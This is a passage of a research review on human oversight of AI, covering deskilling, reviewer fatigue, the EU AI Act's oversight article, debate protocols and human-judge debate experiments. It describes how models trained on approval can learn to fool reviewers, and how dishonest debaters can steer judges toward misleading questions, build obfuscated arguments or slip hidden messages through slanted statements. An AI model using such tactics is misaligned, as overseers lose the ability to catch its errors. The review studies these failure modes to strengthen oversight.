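A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an online post about handing alignment research over to AI, used this mechanism to attack Leike's premise. The commenter argued that choosing research strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer, so evaluation is no longer the easy part. The objection doesn't apply to a machine-checked proof, which leaves little to exploit if the statement is right. It applies most to research plans, since the reviewers in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* overrated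 the model's ideas even though nobody is known to have trained the model on their approval.

It also means that a company can't test its reviewers once and rely on the result. In the example above, a test before training would show that the reviewers catch 55% of errors. Two rounds later they would catch only 21%, but they would see only that the model's work had improved.

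## What does oversight work do to the people who do it?

In the example of a model trained on approval, the reviewers' ability stayed the same. But oversight work may also change the people who do it. A developer who has spent two years reviewing an agent's code has written far less code than before, and may have become worse at spotting errors in it.

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation weakens the people it relies on when something goes wrong. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

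### Left with the hard cases

Bainbridge begins with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate. They also have to monitor the automatic system, and take over or call someone more experienced if it isn't working.

Taking over requires skills that the operators no longer practise. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has only monitored the process for years may handle the controls like a beginner. Because people take over only when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than they did for routine work.

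Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching can't replace that. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. Today's senior software developers are in the same position as those former manual operators.

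An operator who suddenly has to take over doesn't know what has been happening, whereas manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. This is a bigger problem for someone monitoring agents as they work than for someone reviewing finished code, who can usually take time to read.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's research to argue that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little is happening, which overstates the modest decline he found. Her other objection to monitoring applies even to an attentive operator. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't follow them in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", and it is much the same as judging work one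 could not have done.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper is mostly reasoning. The studies she cites on manual skill compare experienced operators with beginners, so they show how much skill an expert could lose but not how fast.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

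Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills because they stop doing the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and argue that overseeing also wears down the attention and judgement it requires.

They describe a person who is trying to get a job done with an agent while following its plan, approving its actions and anticipating what could go wrong. The person has too much to read and falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The person then gets less practice at weighing evidence, and so becomes less able to judge the agent's work and more dependent on the agent.

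Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often evaluate agents by how users respond. A tired overseer may approve a plan because the explanation sounds fluent. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. Those summaries and plans make the next overseer less likely to look closely.

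Fatigue produces this loop only if tired overseers favour work that is easier to approve. Suppose half of an agent's summaries sound confident and half list doubts that the overseer should look into. If the overseer is so tired that they approve 95% of both kinds, training won't favour either. But suppose they approve 95% of the confident summaries and only 76% of the others, because doubts mean more work. If training reproduces the mix of approved summaries, then after five rounds about 75% of summaries will sound confident, even if the agent has as many reasons for doubt as before.

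The evidence for the steps in this argument varies a great deal.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People check a usually reliable system less | Experiments, including the flight simulator study |
| Professionals lose skill when they use AI | Observational, and disputed |
| People who oversee agents become bored and lose touch with the work | Mostly self-reports |
| Users prefer AI systems that agree with them | Experiments |
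| Models trained on people's approval learn to exploit their mistakes | Experiments, partly in doubt |
| Tired overseers' approvals make deployed agents harder to oversee | Argument only |

The self-reports include a complaint that approving a coding agent's actions is "stultifying" and another about having to "babysit the outputs". These reports come from people who chose to write about their experience, so they can't show how common it is. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this may reflect an easier task rather than a loss of ability.

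Much of the evidence also concerns people who use AI to help with their own work, but overseeing is different because checking someone else's work can be good practice. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions turned out. Some may just have become more suspicious, but the result suggests that overseers can improve if they find out what they missed.

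Another objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This gives reason to doubt that people will adapt on their own, but nobody has yet followed overseers of AI agents for long enough to know.

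### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. The best-known evidence that AI can cause it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly use such a system perform without it.

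Four Polish clinics introduced the AI at the end of 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

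Before they had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4%. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

Things other than the doctors' skill could also have changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and they didn't know why over a third of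 patients were examined.

The results with the AI switched on are another reason for caution. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have meant a rate of around 34% here. Perhaps the doctors had started to search less carefully even with the AI's help. But busier doctors, or patients with fewer adenomas, would also lower both rates.

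Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose it in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a "skill reallocation", in which doctors who can count on the AI to point out growths may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

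A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

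| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of up to about five points, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months' more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

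Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore be temporary. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill, since a person can start searching carefully again without relearning how. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

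A loss of either kind would matter for oversight even while the AI is on. Suppose a doctor alone finds 80% of growths, the AI finds 90%, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 2%. If the doctor's rate falls to 63%, the same proportional drop as in Poland, together they miss 3.7%, nearly twice as many, even though the AI is as good as before.

### Too much to check, or too little to do

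Oversight can be tiring because there is too much to check or too little to do. If a developer runs five agents and each asks for approval every two minutes, a prompt arrives every 24 seconds on average. Someone watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may have nothing to do for hours, then have only seconds to understand an emergency.

Checking can add so much work that it cancels out the benefit of automation. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system performed worse when its operators had a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Fewer checks would help such operators but would make passive monitoring jobs duller.

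Bainbridge thought passive monitoring was among the worst kinds of work, because it is very boring and carries a lot of responsibility but gives people no chance to acquire or keep the skills they need to handle that responsibility. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

She also summarises a preliminary study from 1979 that related the design of control systems to operators' health. Operators reported less stress and better health when they received coherent information and could control the process well. They reported more stress and worse health when the process moved fast and they often had to take actions that the controls didn't directly allow. More complex processes went with less stress, so demanding work is not necessarily harmful. These are correlations from an old study, but the stressful conditions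 resemble those of a person who oversees a fast agent through a stream of approval prompts.

Some people who rate or filter material are harmed by what they have to look at. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators in the United States, who said that viewing violent and abusive material had damaged their mental health. Workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of such material for an OpenAI safety filter told TIME magazine in 2023 that the work had left them mentally scarred. A legal settlement and a few interviews can't show how often this happens. This problem is different from fatigue, and a better interface or a more varied task would do little to help someone who has to read about child abuse all day.

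### Responsibility without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

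One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly practised. They made serious errors and stalled the aircraft, but automation had also left them with the kind of rare, hard case that Bainbridge described.

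The Tempe crash is less clear-cut. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had more control than Elish's term implies, since she could have put her phone away. But the NTSB also blamed Uber, and automation complacency was a foreseeable result of the job it had designed. Under the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, her responsibility depends on how far a normal person could have kept paying attention in that job.

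Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a similar criticism of the law. Green surveyed 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. He argues that requiring it does harm, because it makes faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and lets agencies and vendors blame operators for the algorithms' mistakes. He proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval, before using an algorithm.

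The EU's AI Act only partly achieves this. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. This addresses some of Elish's concern, since it makes the provider responsible for giving overseers the means to control the system.

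Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A regulator could read "effectively" as requiring providers to show that overseers catch errors, but the article doesn't set a detection rate or require anyone to measure one.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person independently catches half of the false matches, a quarter will get past both. But if both people always miss the same ones because the resemblance is convincing, half will get past, the same as with one person.

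Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Ordinary coding is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the developer with the agent's 400 lines will generally have to rely on their employer for protection.

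## What does debate assume about its human judge?

Debate could leave the developer with much less to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how it might work on a code change. One AI system writes the change. A second looks for flaws and claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the dispute narrows to one call to a software library, then to whether the library's documentation matches the version in use. The developer looks up the version and decides the debate without understanding the rest of the code.

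This works only if that one check settles everything else and the developer gets it right. Debate theory covers the first condition much more fully than the second.

### One branch of a large tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate. The debaters take turns making short statements, and because only one can win, each gains by attacking the weakest step in the other's case. A full justification would be a tree in which each claim rests on several others, which rest on several more. The debate follows a single branch. If both debaters are strong, the result on that branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game and counting the score.

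One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, one AI system (the proposer) claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. It must split its count between the two halves of the range, and the other system (the critic) disputes the half with the wrong count. They repeat this on the disputed half until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count | Proposer's counts for the two halves | Half the critic disputes |
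|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

At least one of the proposer's two counts must be false each time, because two true counts would add up to the true total. The proposer ends up claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only needs to know that 15 is 3 × 5. The judge has checked four small sums and one number instead of 16 numbers. Doubling the range adds one more sum, so for numbers up to about a million the judge checks 20 sums and one number.

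Irving and colleagues also describe this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge who can make only quick checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP, such as a finished sudoku. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to achieve it.

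In the example, the critic always knew which half was wrong and the judge never made a mistake. Irving and colleagues make a similar assumption about debate in general, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where this holds. They worry that if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, no reply may help. They also worry that a judge of a thousand-page proof might have to rule on a step full of terms they have never seen, and that a person might be able to follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100.

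### What 43 bits measure

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to look at. They count the bits (binary digits) that the judge inspects, in the transcript and in the question itself. The debate query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of bits that always suffices for a correct verdict. Their result covers yes-or-no problems that a circuit can compute, meaning a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs to inspect at most

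log₂(s) + 3 bits.

The proposer first writes down the output of every gate in the circuit. The critic then either accepts these outputs or names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming a gate takes log₂(s) bits, where s is the number of gates. The judge reads the gate's number and three more bits, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. If the proposer has an AND gate turning 1 and 0 into 1, the judge rules against the proposer. For a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, the judge reads 40 + 3 = 43 bits.

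The count leaves out the length of the transcript (about 137 gigabytes here), the work of writing and searching it, and the judge's thinking. A person could read the 43 bits in seconds, as a number of up to 13 digits and three yes-or-no values. But a gate is the simplest possible step, and the judge already knows how the whole circuit fits together. In a debate about code, the last step might be to decide whether a function handles refunds correctly. The answer counts as one bit whether the developer needs ten seconds or two hours to work it out.

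Brown-Cohen and colleagues also write that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That seems too strong, because 20 is the minimum for a problem that depends on every bit of the input, and the upper limit on queries in their formula rises with the size of the circuit.

The result assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power, so it also doesn't show that people will judge correctly. If the judge misreads one bit in 100, about 35% of debates that use 43 bits will contain at least one misreading. A judge who misreads a digit of the gate's number will check a different gate, which is probably correct, and the false claim will win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the bit count would change if the judge also had to consult people about their values.

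### The human oracle

Theorists usually replace the person with a human oracle, a stand-in that answers any question the oversight scheme requires. In the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a computation follows written instructions that sometimes call for human judgement, and the oracle supplies the answer in a single step. The correct result is defined as whatever the instructions yield with the oracle's answers. The theorems can therefore show, at best, that a debate reaches the conclusion a person would reach by working through the entire computation. If that conclusion would be wrong, a perfect debate reaches the same wrong conclusion.

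Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among randomly chosen judges as one remedy for bias, but it helps only where most people are right. If nine judges each independently have a 20% chance of answering a question wrongly, the majority will be wrong only 2% of the time. But if the question misleads people, so that 80% get it wrong, the majority will be wrong 98% of the time.

Debaters could also look for questions that mislead people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a proof that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that more diverse juries may reduce. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested judges with arguments aimed at their biases.

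Irving has since proposed a way to allow for systematic errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. The critic may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and overwrite the judge's answer whenever a debate reaches one of them. If the assumption holds, a capable critic can choose exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and correct the answers. The proposer wins only if its argument would survive changes to any set of answers of that size.

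If ε is 1%, the critic can overwrite the answers to 100 of 10,000 possible questions. An argument that needs a majority of 1,000 answers, and starts with 650 in its favour, still has at least 550 and wins. An argument that needs ten answers to all be "yes" loses if the critic changes even one, even if its conclusion is true. If only 50 of the questions bear on a specialised subject, the critic can overwrite all of them, so no true claim about that subject can win.

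### When debaters choose the questions

The assumption is also incomplete unless it specifies which questions the 1% refers to. These could be natural questions, which people normally face, or induced questions, which trained debaters end up putting to the judge. The two kinds may be very different.

Suppose judges are wrong about 100 of 10,000 natural questions, so the assumption holds. A company then runs 1,000 debates, each ending with one question to the judge. If these were typical natural questions, the judge would get about ten wrong. But training rewards a proposer for winning, so it may learn to steer debates towards the 100 questions that mislead judges. If half of the debates end on one of those, the judge gives 500 wrong answers, even though judges are still wrong about only 1% of natural questions.

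Irving's rule for the critic doesn't easily solve this. If the critic's 1% limit applies to induced questions, it can correct only ten of the 500 wrong answers. If the limit applies to natural questions, the critic can choose all 100 misleading questions and correct all 500 answers, but it has to identify which questions mislead people. The company also has to know how common each question naturally is to tell whether the critic has exceeded its limit. The critic would also gain great power over unusual subjects. New research raises many questions that hardly anyone has faced before, and together they might all fall within the 1%.

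Measuring ε is also hard, because the questions that matter most have no answer key. A larger team of experts with more time could recheck a sample of answers, which would reveal mistakes from haste or ignorance but not mistakes the experts share. An ε of one percent may also be optimistic. The freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues still got 26% wrong after their research, although a debate is supposed to end on something much easier than the original question.

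### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can fail even with a judge who never errs. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong.

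The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but no published method can find its factors in a practical amount of time. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but if an opponent could reliably identify a false one, they could also factor the number.

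Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this particular argument, but they could build less obvious ones for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, the debater combines reasonable-sounding claims that would support the wrong answer, each with about an even chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is less than one in 1,000. The debater doesn't need to know which are false, and the opponent may have no way to find out.

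Suppose the judge faces two arguments of 1,000 steps each, one sound and the other with a single false step. If the judge checks ten random steps in each, the chance of finding the flaw is 1%. If the judge misses it, the two arguments look the same, because each has ten correct steps and an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere but can't point to it. The judge would have to check 500 steps in each to have an even chance of finding the flaw, and debate was supposed to make that much checking unnecessary.

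In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly worked out, the honest debater could often win only if the judge was at least 99% sure of a single step. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

The problem doesn't arise in the prime-counting example because the critic can count the primes in each half. The 2018 theory gave debaters unlimited computing power, which made such checks possible. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the debaters' computing power and avoids obfuscation by having them write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a code change, that would mean documenting how and why every part works. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument written this way can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

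### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the critic no longer has to find the flaw. Each round goes as follows:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
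4. The debate moves on to that claim. In the last round, the judge's own answer decides whether the estimate was right.

The prover gains if it correctly says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and it gains more when the error is large. Suppose the prover breaks its claim into ten smaller ones, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point, so obfuscation gains the prover very little.

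The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the difference is manageable when each claim splits into only a few parts. Their upper limit includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover now has a harder task, because the estimator can defeat a true argument by doubting each part a little. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 35% chance of being true. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × δ chance of changing whenever each part has at most a δ chance of being wrong.

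Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it. If 66 papers do, at least 17 of them, or about one in four, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough, and ρ is 50.

A prover with a true but unstable argument loses, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. Mathematical proofs are an extreme case, since every step has to be right, and they suggest sending these to a proof checker instead. The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller question that comes up. Even then, the guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular question.

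The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 version corrects this. The human oracle's judgment is still final, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

### What the 2026 papers change

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. If the proposer's argument is too sensitive to small errors, the critic points this out and wins at once, as it would against the claim backed by 50 papers out of 99. Otherwise the critic picks one part at random. If the claim is false but the proposer says 66 papers support it, the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so a random pick from the 66 finds an error about a quarter of the time. For other kinds of argument, the critic calculates how often to pick each part so that its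 chance of finding an error is still at least 1/ρ.

This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The critic needs to understand only how the argument fits together and doesn't have to know which parts are false.

If it takes d rounds to reach a step that the judge can assess, one debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that minimum is one in 64, and at that probability it takes 191 debates to have a 95% chance of exposing the claim. Each debate ends with one question, so the judge has to answer 191 questions. That is far fewer than the 970,299 steps in a full tree with 99 parts at each split, but more than the single step the judge has to examine when the debaters are all-powerful.

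Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which it can question but not look inside. The number of questions any such protocol asks grows in line with ρᵈ. They think it implausible that anyone could look inside, since that would mean reading the code behind a person's judgement.

Their proofs assume that the judge's answers are correct. Suppose instead that the judge makes a random mistake on 1% of the final steps. An honest proposer would then lose at least one of its 191 debates 85% of the time, so a single loss would prove little. The judge would have to compare how often proposers lose, which might be 1% of debates for an honest one and 2.5% for a dishonest one. Telling these apart reliably would take several hundred debates. More debates wouldn't help with questions the judge always gets wrong.

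Mistakes by the judge may do even more damage during training. Earlier theory mostly assumed that debaters know how the judge will rule. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that have to learn this from verdicts and never see the true answers. They construct problems in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts force it to make on the order of d × k mistakes. With d = 20, ten wrong verdicts could lead to about 200 mistakes. When a model learns from labelled examples instead, its error rate can fall to roughly the share of wrong labels. The constructed problems are worst cases, and real training may go better.

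Lechner and colleagues also describe problems that debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but can never learn if they compete. This is a difficulty for debate because its safety depends on competition.

A debater may also influence the judge in other ways, even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* models a debate in which a debater can slant each of its statements too slightly for its opponent to challenge, and over a long debate these slants can convey a message unrelated to the question.

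*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) argues that it may be unrealistic to require two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful, as debate does. In its scheme, a single AI system proves its answer to a judge, who spot-checks some of the human judgements behind it. The answer must not change if a small fraction of those judgements are wrong. If it can withstand errors in 1% of them, the judge needs on the order of 100 spot checks.

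This requirement is similar to stability and Irving's rule, and like them it excludes arguments that depend on a few crucial answers. Chen and colleagues consider the requirement natural because people make mistakes anyway, and suggest that rephrasing a question or asking several people could make more tasks qualify. That would reduce random errors, but a question that misleads most people would still get the wrong answer.

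## How well do human judges do in debate experiments?

Debate theory mostly assumes that the judge gets the last step right, and experiments test how well real people judge. In most of them, the judge chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, with a debater arguing for each. A judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time, so a judge's accuracy means little unless we also know how well the judge would have done without the debaters.

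### The first experiments

In the earliest tests, debate did not help human judges. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long story write one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole story did no better with these arguments than without them. The same team's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and accuracy again stayed about the same.

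Judges did better with longer debates between skilled debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited debaters from a university debating team, who could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. Human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy with a single expert. Debate lost this advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and selecting among them. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates and 60% without help, while AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time, respectively.

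### When the judge can see everything

Hiding the story from the judge gives debate an advantage that it may not have elsewhere. A debater can sometimes settle the question by quoting one sentence that the judge had no other way to see. By contrast, the developer reviewing an agent's 400 lines can already see line 310 but doesn't know that it is unsafe.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, using AI models as both debaters and judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though judges did best when they read the article themselves. When the judge could see everything, as in mathematics and logic questions, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone. On the text-only questions of this kind, a judge that was the same model as the debaters did worse after a debate than without one.

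Debate did beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone but believes whatever a consultant argues. That judge would score 50% with a consultant. If the judge learned nothing from a debate, the score would stay at 70%, and debate would seem 20 points better than consultancy.

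Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI argued for the answer it thought was right, which is closer to how people would use it. Judges believed a lone AI consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When the AI faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting its wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting its right ones. Part of the improvement may therefore come from judges being stricter overall, since a judge who hears an objection to every answer will reject more answers, both right and wrong.

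### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate can correct views people already hold. Half of the 68 participants had mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. They judged specific claims as true or false before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and could ask it questions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream beliefs (15 points) but could have been due to chance for the sceptics (5 points).

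The consultancy sessions show how a persuasive adviser can do harm even if people follow it more often when it is right. In 83 sessions, the judge started out wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer. The judge switched in 75% of these, which produced 62 corrections. In 140 sessions, the judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. The judge switched in 51% of these, which produced 71 new mistakes. Mistakes outnumbered corrections because the judge started out right in more of these sessions.

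Judges also had a better sense of how confident to be after debates than after consultancies, though still not a good one. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always said they were 50% sure would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancies and only slightly worse than they did after debates.

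People who are unsure seem especially vulnerable to a lone persuader. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their answer. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also gave AI persuaders a smaller advantage than it gave human ones. Overseers whose work is beyond their knowledge will usually have little confidence in their answers.

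### One short debate per person

The most thorough study with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which Carro, Mester and colleagues published in October 2026. It reports five experiments with a total of 507 people, in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters knew more than their judges but had no text that the judges couldn't see.

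The questions came from ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States restricted an existing supersonic market in the 1970s or that it gave up on research into one. After reading a debate about the specific statements, they chose again. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with the false general belief.

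Among the 92 people who judged a debate this way, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

| | Right at first | Switched to the wrong answer | Wrong at first | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 38 | 4 (11%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 41 | 18 (44%) | 39 | 16 (41%) |

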